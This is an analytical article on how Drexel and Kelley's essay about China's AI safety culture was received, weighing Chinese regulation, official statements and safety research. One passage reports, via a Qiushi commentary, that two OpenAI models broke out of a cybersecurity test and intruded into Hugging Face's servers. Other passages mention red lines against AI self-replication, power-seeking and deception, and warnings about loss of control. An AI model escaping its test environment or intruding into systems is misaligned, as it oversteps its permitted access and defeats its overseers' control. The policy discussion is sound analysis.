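# Reception and critiques of Hannah Kelley's argument on Chinese AI safety culture

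## What Drexel and Kelley argued in 2023 and who responded

The policy analysts Hannah Kelley and Bill Drexel argued in 2023 that an accident with artificial intelligence (AI) is more likely to become a catastrophe in China than anywhere else. The journal Foreign Affairs published their essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), on 30 May. Both then worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Kelley was a research assistant who studied US technology strategy and international cooperation on technology. Drexel was an associate fellow who worked on AI, technology competition and national security. By the time of *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he had become a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank.

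Drexel and Kelley use Chernobyl as their model. The Soviet reactor exploded in 1986, while the superpowers were focused on the arms race. Drexel and Kelley blame the scale of the disaster on weak safety measures and an authoritarian government that mishandled the crisis. They fear that US–Chinese competition over AI will also draw attention away from accidents.

Drexel and Kelley focus on nearer-term accidents and set aside the fear that a superhuman AI might one day threaten humanity's existence. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of share value. In 2022, drug researchers used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours, to show how easily someone could do it. NotPetya, a cyberattack that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, spread to computers around the world. None of these events happened in China or required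 frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. So a country some way behind the frontier could still have an accident of this kind.

### The steps of the argument

Drexel and Kelley's argument starts from censorship. They write that when a disaster happens in the United States, it fills the news and tighter rules tend to follow. They cite the train derailment near East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, after which state legislators took up new safety regulations. By contrast, they say, the Chinese Communist Party stifles news of disasters that officials have mishandled and routinely falsifies death tolls. In their most extreme example, they attribute nearly 200,000 premature deaths, which the government has never acknowledged, to at least 40 Chinese nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996.

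Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia". They argue that a public that hears little about accidents cannot learn from them or press for change, and that business owners who answer to nobody grow careless. In their view, China therefore lacks a strong safety culture, the shared habits by which people and organisations notice, report and reduce the risks of what they build.

Their main example from ordinary life is the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou. After a public outcry, the government promised reforms, and the wreckage was buried. Drexel and Kelley group the crash with the toxic toothpaste of 2007 and the poisoned infant formula of 2008 as scandals that produced scapegoats but did little for public safety. These cases fit the argument less well than the nuclear tests do, because people in China did hear about them. In their account, the reforms that should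 have followed failed, but the essay offers no accident figures to show this. Drexel and Kelley respond to the point about publicity by arguing that Xi Jinping has since tightened control of the media, so a similar accident today would be less likely to become public.

Drexel and Kelley argue that this amnesia leads to techno-optimism, the belief that new technology brings far more benefit than harm. Their evidence is a poll, *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), for which Ipsos questioned 19,504 adults online in 28 countries in late 2021. In China, 78% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country polled. The figure was 35% in the United States, and the average across countries was 52%. In the United States, 52% said that such products made them nervous, compared with 30% in China.

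The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence than Drexel and Kelley need. They describe the respondents as weighing AI's benefits against its risks, but the question was about the "drawbacks" of products and services, which probably makes most people think of annoyances and lost jobs sooner than pathogens or a failed power grid. Ipsos also cautions that its online sample in China was more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The results from other countries are a bigger problem for the argument. Agreement reached 71% in India and 70% in Peru, where the press is much freer than in China, and Ipsos noted that trust in companies that use AI was higher in emerging countries than in rich ones. Fast economic growth could explain much of China's optimism without censorship. Drexel and Kelley partly concede this when they remark that technology and the escape from poverty arrived together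 in China.

Drexel and Kelley illustrate this attitude to risk with the case of He Jiankui, the scientist who announced in 2018 that he had secretly edited the genes of human embryos and that babies had been born from them. They stress that He expected praise in China and at first received it, and that the government turned on him only after an outcry abroad. He probably failed to give the children the resistance to HIV he intended, and may have made them more prone to other diseases. He went to prison and has since returned to research. The case shows that one man was reckless and that the government was slow to object, but it is harder to say whether it shows what Chinese scientists in general think. The essay relies on Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive and AI veteran, for evidence about the technology industry. Lee wrote approvingly that Beijing will live with risks that would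 frighten off American politicians.

Drexel and Kelley argue that haste makes all this worse. China's government wants the country to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it spends tens of billions of dollars a year on the sector. They accept the common worry that competition pushes everyone to cut corners, but they think a challenger that feels behind will take more risks than the leader. They list earlier rushed efforts in China that ended badly. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farms and multiply steel output, led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. In 1996, during a rush into the commercial satellite business, a rocket crashed into a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people.

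The last part of Drexel and Kelley's argument, and the part with the best evidence, is that when something goes wrong, officials hide it because reporting bad news to a superior could harm their careers. The problem then grows without the knowledge of anyone who could stop it. In the 1990s local officials concealed for years that people were catching HIV through the blood trade. At least a million people were infected, and many of the officials were promoted. The government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, and the virus went on to infect more than 8,000 people worldwide and kill 774. The government then spent $850 million on public health measures to prevent a repeat. But when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the authorities did not acknowledge that it spread between people until 20 January 2020, by which time seven million travellers had left the city.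 They also harassed and detained doctors and journalists who tried to raise the alarm.

Drexel and Kelley therefore make two claims: that censorship, optimism and haste make accidents more likely in China, and that the fear of reporting bad news would make an accident there more damaging. Either claim could be true without the other. If Chinese engineers turned out to be as careful as any others, the first would be wrong but the second would be little affected, since the SARS and COVID-19 cover-ups did not depend on enthusiasm for technology. Both claims rely on analogy. Drexel and Kelley state that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis, and every Chinese disaster they cite comes from another field.

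### Objections and remedies

Drexel and Kelley foresaw the objections that China regulates AI more readily than the United States does and that it lags behind in the most advanced and therefore riskiest systems. They reply to the first that much of Beijing's AI legislation serves to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. They reply to the second that a country can have a dangerous model without inventing it, because people can steal or copy advanced models, alter them and remove their safety features.

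A translation problem that the essay does not discuss complicates the reply about regulation. Chinese official texts on AI use the word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. A rule about AI *anquan* may deal with dangerous system failures or with hackers and politically unwelcome text, and many rules deal with some of each. An English translator's choice of word can make the same document look like accident prevention or censorship. Drexel and Kelley in effect read the rules as security for the regime. That may be right for many of the rules, but confirming it would require reading them individually.

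Drexel and Kelley propose that American industry and government restrict the flow to China of AI research that others could easily turn into weapons, including research shared through joint ventures and Chinese investment. They want American diplomats to promote global safety standards for AI. They also urge the United States and its partners to watch advanced AI laboratories around the world for signs of danger and prepare for failures that cross borders, much as the US government already monitors Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations. They write that the United States also runs a high risk of damaging failures, because its companies pioneer new capabilities, and would be wise to strengthen its own safety work.

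### What Kelley said in her own name

The essay doesn't show which of its two authors wrote what, but *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, from the same year, labels each answer by speaker. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council who edits the China-Russia Report newsletter, interviewed them.

Kelley was more careful about optimism in her interview with Webster than the essay is. She said that optimism about AI does not by itself make China more dangerous. She blamed what produces the optimism: a loose safety culture, a drive to go where Americans will not, a long history of mismanaged crises and state-induced amnesia. This makes her argument less vulnerable to the weakness of the Ipsos figures, since the number of people in India who share the optimism matters less if it is only a symptom. But she still needs other evidence that these causes are at work in Chinese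 AI, and in the interview she draws it, as the essay does, from epidemics and other past disasters.

Webster also asked whether anyone in China was warning about AI. Kelley answered that relatively few people were, and that it was unclear how much influence they had. She added that whistleblowers there have essentially no protection, and that the authorities had harassed, detained and discredited people who spoke up about SARS, COVID-19 and contaminated blood. She said China's support for international standards raised the question "Is it all for show?", given how differently it behaved at home. Drexel mentioned a survey of Chinese writing on AI safety from before ChatGPT, by Jeff Ding of George Washington University, in which the writers seemed somewhat peripheral. He also mentioned a handful of Chinese signatures on recent open letters about AI risk.

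If silence in China counts as amnesia and speech counts as show, almost nothing a Chinese scientist or official could say would be evidence against the argument. Kelley's argument can still be tested, though, because she contrasts what China says with its conduct at home, and outsiders can check at least some of that conduct: what the rules require, whether anyone enforces them, and what companies do before they release a model.

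Drexel had passed on a remark that America was in its *Black Mirror* phase with technology, after the dystopian television series, while China was still in its *Star Trek* phase, after the hopeful one. Kelley added that the United States had once been in the hopeful phase too and had left it through hard lessons. Since Chinese media carried no such lessons, she did not see China making that jump "anytime soon".

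Drexel and Kelley emphasised different policies. Drexel favoured monitoring Chinese laboratories and limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, and called the American restrictions on chip exports a step in that direction. He doubted that China would keep to international norms without solid verification. Kelley wanted democracies to write such norms. She agreed that not everyone would follow them but thought them worth having because they give other countries a concrete standard for judging behaviour.

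### Who responded

Few published responses name the essay. The warmest came from Webster, who told his readers that he highly recommended it and did not challenge its main claim in his questions. A news digest, Improve the News' *China's CCP Warns of AI Risks*, summarised the argument under the label "Anti-China narrative", without naming the essay in its text. It set this against a "Pro-China narrative", in which Beijing recognises AI's risks and calls for shared international governance. Drexel and Kelley had written that the danger of accidents was most severe in China; the digest's cruder version was that low accountability there is "likely to produce an AI catastrophe".

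The only critical work known to cite the essay is Khlaaf and West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf and West group the essay with other writing about a supposed AI arms race with China. They argue that people use such reasoning to discard the strict risk limits that engineers worked out for nuclear technology during the Cold War. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and West say that American AI companies now make that decision themselves, using China as an excuse, and so bring the United States closer to the autocratic habits it claims to oppose.

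This criticism is partly unfair to Drexel and Kelley, who asked for more safety work in the United States and nowhere proposed lower standards. But Khlaaf and West do identify a weakness in the essay. It treats recklessness mainly as a failing of authoritarian states and of challengers who feel behind, and gives little reason to think that a democracy afraid of losing its lead would behave much better.

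Drexel repeated the claim in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS report written with Caleb Withers instead of Kelley. Drexel and Withers called the outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject, and listed "deficient safety cultures" among the conditions that make AI development dangerous. The report drew some discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people interested in AI risk write. In the thread *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, one commenter called the report relatively hawkish and said they had too little expertise to endorse it, but had moved towards its view. The commenter also quoted a passage in which Drexel and Withers saw recent signs of "some budding AI safety consciousness" in China, a concession missing from the 2023 essay. Another participant, who had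 lived in China for a decade, complained more generally that people often confidently share inaccurate ideas about the country.

Other critics respond to the broader view that China does not care about AI safety. In the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, disagreed with unnamed "influential voices" who hold this view. Her colleague Tse, in the Time opinion piece *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, rejected the inference that if China ignores safety, America may as well do the same. Drexel and Kelley drew the opposite conclusion, that China's carelessness was a reason for Americans to take accidents more seriously. Evidence that Chinese laboratories and regulators do care about safety would still count against their claim that accidents are more likely in China,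 but much less against their claim that officials would hide one.

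## Whether China's regulations and the Bletchley Declaration answer the argument

Kelley contrasted what China says abroad with how it behaves at home. Its regulations are the easiest part of its behaviour at home for outsiders to check, because the government publishes them. Six weeks after the essay appeared, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) described Beijing as leading the way in AI regulation. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. His work covers Chinese AI governance in general and doesn't address the essay, but it is a good test of Drexel and Kelley's claim that Beijing's rules mostly keep companies obedient and competitive.

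### From recommendation algorithms to agents

China had hardly any AI rules in 2017, when its government adopted a national AI plan. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era". In those years the science ministry ran AI policy, and China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11% to 48% in one year. Rules came after 2020, while the Party was reining in China's technology companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, took over from the science ministry and wrote them. The CAC's original job was managing online content.

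The CAC's first AI regulation, from March 2022, covers the algorithms that select the news, videos and goods people see. Providers must be more open about how the algorithms work, let users control personalisation, and promote "positive energy" and socialist values. The next, from January 2023, covers deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound that seem real). Providers must label what AI has generated and register users under their real names, and some applications need approval.

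Providers also had to evaluate their algorithms' *anquan* (safety or security). According to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, these evaluations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. The Party worried that recommendation algorithms could push aside the official top stories. Evaluations of this kind would not catch a model that helps someone design a pathogen.

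Drexel and Kelley described the rules of early 2023 fairly well. Singer and Sheehan agree that content control was the top priority in this period and that the safety concerns then growing in the West had little influence. They also found many provisions too vague to enforce, including the duty to spread positive energy. The parts that lasted were the mandatory register, where companies had to enter their algorithms, and what officials learned from dealing with those companies about which information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible.

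The CAC then turned to generative AI. In April 2023, a month before the essay, it published draft rules that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, and companies, Baidu in particular, lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, was softer and included many of the scholars' suggestions.

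This episode doesn't fit well with the picture of a system in which nobody tells officials what they don't want to hear. But the experts were telling the CAC that its rules were too strict, and the leadership had its own reasons to agree. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, the United States had restricted chip exports, and economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022. Objecting to a rule when the country's leaders want growth is easier than reporting an accident that will embarrass them.

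In July 2026, Sheehan wrote in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China had the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, and that they had not dramatically slowed innovation. Providers must register their models and have them tested. Experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards, and regulators keep revising the system. Regulators have used it to require end-to-end labelling of AI-generated content and to set strict rules for companion chatbots, which people use for company or intimacy. They are now adding safeguards for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

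Rules for companions and agents are hard to explain purely as censorship, so the essay's account no longer fits the whole body of regulation. But the gap that matters most for accidents remains. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from July 2026, that China concentrates on the safety of applications and makes only modest demands of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which applications run. Drexel and Kelley had warned about people copying a powerful model and removing its safety features, a danger that lies in the foundation model and that labels on videos do not address.

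### Control, growth and the feeling of being behind

Singer and Sheehan show that obedience and competitiveness, the two purposes the essay saw in Chinese AI law, often conflict. China's leaders loosen control to help companies grow when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when many in the Party believed China had largely caught up with the United States, the government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and ruined much of the private tutoring industry. It loosened control after ChatGPT was released. The success of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 restored the leaders' confidence while the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan thought this combination, which had not occurred since AI became a priority in 2017, would make policy harder to predict.

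This supports one part of Drexel and Kelley's essay. They argued that a challenger who feels behind takes more risks, and China relaxed its draft rules when it felt furthest behind. But if the carelessness comes from being behind, it should fade as the gap closes. Lu thinks something like this has happened. She wrote that decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant, low priority when Chinese models lagged, and that Beijing talks about it more now that the models are approaching the frontier.

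However, confidence has so far brought back ideological control. A government that tightens its rules because it feels strong may tighten those on political speech and leave the testing of dangerous capabilities unchanged. Closing the gap removes an excuse for neglecting safety, but Chinese leaders would still have to want such testing.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Five months after the essay, China appeared to answer the charge of indifference directly. On 1 November 2023 it joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other parties in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England. The signatories recognised the risks of frontier AI and committed to working together to identify and reduce them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had invited China despite criticism from his predecessor, Liz Truss.

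Sheehan called China's decision to attend and sign significant, but he did not think it settled what the leadership believed. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Chinese officials had also said repeatedly that they feared exclusion from international rule-making, and signing kept them involved whether or not they shared the concerns in the text.

Drexel was more sceptical when he spoke to Time for Henshall (2023), *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*. Days before the summit, several Chinese academics had signed a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel found this very interesting because the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and he suspected that the signatories had cleared it with officials. He said official approval might reflect real concern, but it might also mean that Beijing gained something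 else from the discussion, such as time to work on its own AI.

Drexel also pointed to the speech by Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology. Wu defended the open release of AI models, from which China benefits, and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American chip restrictions. Drexel said that anyone who thought the summit was bringing the two countries together was overlooking the broader relationship, because the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China. He added that American diplomats often complain that China puts its rivalry with America ahead of shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks. In the same article, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave a counterexample from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet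 Union agreed in 1968 on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite being on bad terms.

Most of Drexel's reply concerns whether China will cooperate with the United States, not whether Chinese laboratories are careful. A government might refuse to work with a rival that is cutting off its supply of chips and still be strict with its own companies, or it might sign a declaration abroad and neglect AI safety at home. The Bletchley Declaration is therefore weak evidence for either side and does little to undermine the essay.

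### From the Third Plenum to "loss of control"

Chinese leaders' statements to their own officials are better evidence, though the wording is often hard to interpret. For years senior Party figures had called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", which Sheehan read as mainly about national security and sovereign control of the technology. Xi Jinping went further in his October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, calling for AI to always remain under human control. An expert committee of the science ministry had used almost the same words two years earlier, but it had far less authority than Xi.

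In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years at which Party leaders set economic and social policy, called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan inferred the word's meaning from its context. The clause is in a passage on public security that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while AI-generated content comes up briefly in a separate section. He concluded with confidence that the leaders did not mean censorship and seemed to have in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

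This is the clearest early evidence against the view that Beijing's interest in AI safety is only about political control, though it is just one clause. An official explainer listed jobs, privacy and international relations among AI's risks and did not mention the extreme ones, but a later article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". In 2024, Sheehan found mounting evidence that China shared Western concerns about extreme risks, but he noted that Chinese policy advisers still repeated an old Party phrase that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. He thought a new institution for testing frontier models would be a stronger signal. CnAISDA, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, launched the following February.

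Xi spoke much more directly on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and named "loss of control" as a risk. Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote for DigiChina that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. He had raised the danger in January at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, but he was discussing future technologies in general.

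Arcesati doubted that the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi did distinguish "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and power in a world full of AI.

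Lu gave more weight to where the remarks came in the speech. Leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in a list, and Xi now put it near the front. She also saw why he might do so for effect, since China wants to lead internationally on AI and many of the people it hopes to win over care about these risks. It was not yet clear whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, or whether action would follow. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected some action soon, with more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. However, she noted that Xi had reaffirmed support for open-source AI despite the safety worries.

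Official commentary after the speech gives some support to Arcesati's caution. Two days later, the website of the theory journal Qiushi published *Let AI, This Swift Horse, Run Fast and Steady* (2026), named after a line from the speech. The commentator listed biased algorithms, narrow information diets, misuse of data and a growing development gap, but did not mention loss of control. On 24 July the same website published Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), which discussed how two OpenAI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and intruded into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real, and wanted agents to have clear limits and traceable actions. Zhong also blamed America's market-first approach for the incident. The article is good evidence that the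 subject is no longer taboo, but a Chinese writer risks very little by discussing an American accident, so we can infer little from it about how officials would treat a Chinese one.

The security services seem to have other fears. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could be an immediate threat to the Party's hold on power, according to *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke concluded in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. Her conclusion is close to what Drexel and Kelley said about the purpose of China's rules. The same government can hold both fears, and different ministries may weigh them differently.

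Chen's warning came a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls on China. The foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a Cold War script. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree with observers who took this as a refusal to cooperate on safety at all. They found that the official attacks focused overwhelmingly on what Amodei said about China and hardly discussed slowing down. Chinese technology and policy circles, like many Americans, were sceptical of Amodei's motives and of whether a slowdown could work. A few influential policy people told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in slowing down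 as one response.

In November, Qiushi published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals contrary to human expectations and threatens human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The Qiushi article did not call for slowing AI development, and some may read it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Days later, Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

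Together, these statements make it hard to argue that China's leaders see AI only as a source of growth and political trouble. They are much weaker evidence of whether anyone inside a Chinese company behaves differently as a result.

### Rules and habits

Drexel addressed the regulations again in *Promethean Rivalry*, his CNAS report of April 2025, which Kelley did not co-author. He wrote that the United States and China influence catastrophic risks from AI through diplomatic agreements, industry forums and their domestic safety cultures. Of these, he thought China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" was probably the greatest danger. He granted that China regulates AI but treated its safety culture as a separate matter.

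He is right that a country can have safety regulation without a safety culture. A regulator can make a company test its model, but a safety culture also requires that engineers who find faults the tests missed feel able to report them. The reforms after SARS, for example, did not protect the doctors in Wuhan who raised the alarm about COVID-19. More AI regulation would not, on its own, show that the next warning will reach more people.

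But rules can also affect habits. Mandatory registration and testing give officials some information about a model before the public can use it, which should make it harder for a problem to grow without their knowledge. How much this helps depends on what the tests look for. If they mostly look for forbidden content, officials will learn little about other dangers. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons or can evade its operators would do far more to weaken Drexel and Kelley's claim that accidents are more likely in China. Even those tests would not weaken their claim about cover-ups, because a regulator who knows about a danger can still hide it from the public.

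Evidence of enforcement would also help, such as a case in which regulators delayed a model because it failed a dangerous-capability test or punished a company for hiding a fault. Sheehan's account of an expanding system makes such cases more plausible than they were in 2023. But he also describes technical research on frontier safety as a newer field in China than in the United States, and regulators can't require good tests that nobody has developed.

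Drexel and Sheehan reach opposite policy conclusions from this. Drexel wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible, and thinks outcompeting China in spreading AI around the world may do more for safety than limited agreements would. He also wants American leaders to talk less about existential risk, because developing countries suspect that strict safety regimes would hold them back, and China encourages this suspicion. The Washington Examiner column *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* shares his doubts about cooperation and proposes special visas for Chinese AI researchers who defect.

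Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange some methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, Americans should want even an adversary to have it. He thinks detailed talks reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, and he doesn't ask Americans to take Chinese officials at their word. He would also refuse to trade chips for promises about safety.

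Drexel's own diagnosis creates a difficulty for his plan. If the danger is the safety culture inside Chinese laboratories, winning customers away from them does not change that culture, and a laboratory that is losing has more reason to hurry, as the essay itself argued about challengers. Sheehan's exchanges would at least reach the people who run the tests, and Drexel's report rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium-low, the highest rating among the four areas it covers.

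## Whether Chinese researchers and public attitudes answer the argument

The exchanges that Sheehan proposes would need Chinese partners who worry about the same dangers as their American counterparts. Kelley told Webster in 2023 that relatively few people in China were warning about AI and that their influence was unclear. Almost no one has responded to that remark directly, but Chinese scientists have made or signed many statements relevant to it.

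### Warnings from eminent scientists

The most prominent of them is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the only person in China with a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In October 2023 he and other Chinese academics joined Western scientists in publishing *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They called for tighter regulation and for governments and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and governance. The call caught Drexel's attention before the Bletchley summit, and he told Henshall that it surprised observers because people in China voice such concerns less often than people in the West. Drexel guessed that the scientists had cleared it with officials. If so, Yao was not defying the government, but at least one official was content for him to say it.

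Yao has been just as blunt at home. In a speech at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

He is also one of the main organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems: copying or improving themselves autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. The signatories included the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and, in a personal capacity, ByteDance's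 head of research. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, also signed. He chaired the science ministry committee that called in 2021 for AI to stay under human control. In May 2023, the month Drexel and Kelley's essay appeared, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

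Gao Wen is less well known abroad, but his case may be more telling. Gao is a computer scientist who briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018. In late 2023 he wrote two articles for newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department that raised the possibility that AI could cause the "extinction of humanity". Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI describe the articles in their spring 2024 report on the state of AI safety in China. They note that such discussions had previously taken place mostly at AI conferences. They also found that Kai-Fu Lee, whose remarks Drexel and Kelley had used to illustrate the Chinese industry's appetite for risk, now wanted AI companies to devote a minimum share of staff or money to safety.

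So Kelley was probably right that the group was small, but several of its members can reach the leadership. Yao and Gao's freedom to speak doesn't answer her remark about whistleblowers. They warned about what AI in general might do one day, and neither accused a Chinese company of hiding a fault or an official of ignoring one. An engineer who reported a dangerous failure at work would be taking a much bigger risk than a celebrated professor who talks about the future of humanity.

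### CnAISDA and the question of influence

In February 2025 the same circle launched CnAISDA, a network of existing bodies that includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a centre at Tsinghua, announced it at the AI summit in Paris.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues described CnAISDA as having little capacity of its own. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA did not test frontier models, though some of its members did. Its website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress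 different things to different audiences.

That sounds a lot like Kelley's question about whether it was all for show. Singer and colleagues think the experts' concern is genuine, but that the government backed them mostly because it wanted a seat in international discussions. They call the experts a minority within a policy world focused far more on development, though they saw signs that the group was gaining influence. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

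Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference that summer as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The results were mixed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reported that CnAISDA hosted the event's first plenary on AI safety and that the organisers released a governance plan with detailed safety proposals, but that it was unclear how anyone would carry the plan out. In October, Singer and the same two colleagues wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that they still saw obstacles to CnAISDA turning its ambitions into actual influence.

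One obstacle is that other advisers rank the dangers differently. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raises the broader objection that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength, with its own political goals at the centre, and that this seriously constrains what individual scientists and companies can do about safety.

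Xi's July 2026 speech was close to what Yao and Xue had been saying for years, which is consistent with their having had influence. But leaders could also have reached the same view simply by noticing how strong Chinese models had become. Statements alone can't show which happened. It would be much better evidence if officials adopted a policy against the interests of Chinese AI companies and someone could trace it to these advisers.

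### Research papers and company disclosures

Research is harder to produce for show than a statement is. For its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI counted papers and preprints on frontier AI safety to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It found an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. The count included only papers on frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models or AI for scientific research, so it left out a lot of safety work on smaller models. But Concordia AI defined safety broadly enough to include watermarks for AI-generated text and deepfake detection, which have little to do with the accidents Drexel and Kelley feared. Other papers were much more relevant, such as tests of whether models seek power or would help someone misuse chemistry.

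Chinese research output on AI safety has kept growing. In his 2025 opinion piece for Time, Tse wrote that the number of technical papers on frontier AI safety in China had more than doubled over the past year. On 14 July 2026, Concordia AI published that year's edition of its report, according to its *AI Safety in China* archive. The podcast host Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China that month, discusses Concordia AI's database in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. By mid-2026, the database was gaining 50 to 60 new papers a month. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, which would mean that the two no longer differ by orders of magnitude.

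This is strong evidence that some people in China work on the subject, but weaker evidence about safety culture, because most of the researchers do not build the leading models. Concordia AI identified 11 key research groups in 2024 by looking for people who appeared among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers. Most of the groups were at universities, with a few in industry and state-backed laboratories. One of the industry groups, Microsoft Research Asia, belongs to an American company, and at another, ByteDance Research, the people who did the relevant work were in the United States.

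Labenz found the same pattern two years later. China has no equivalent of the independent non-profit groups where much Western safety research began, so people with institutional careers do the work in universities. He asked one professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, an American forecast of how AI might escape human control. The professor said they didn't, because it was "too political".

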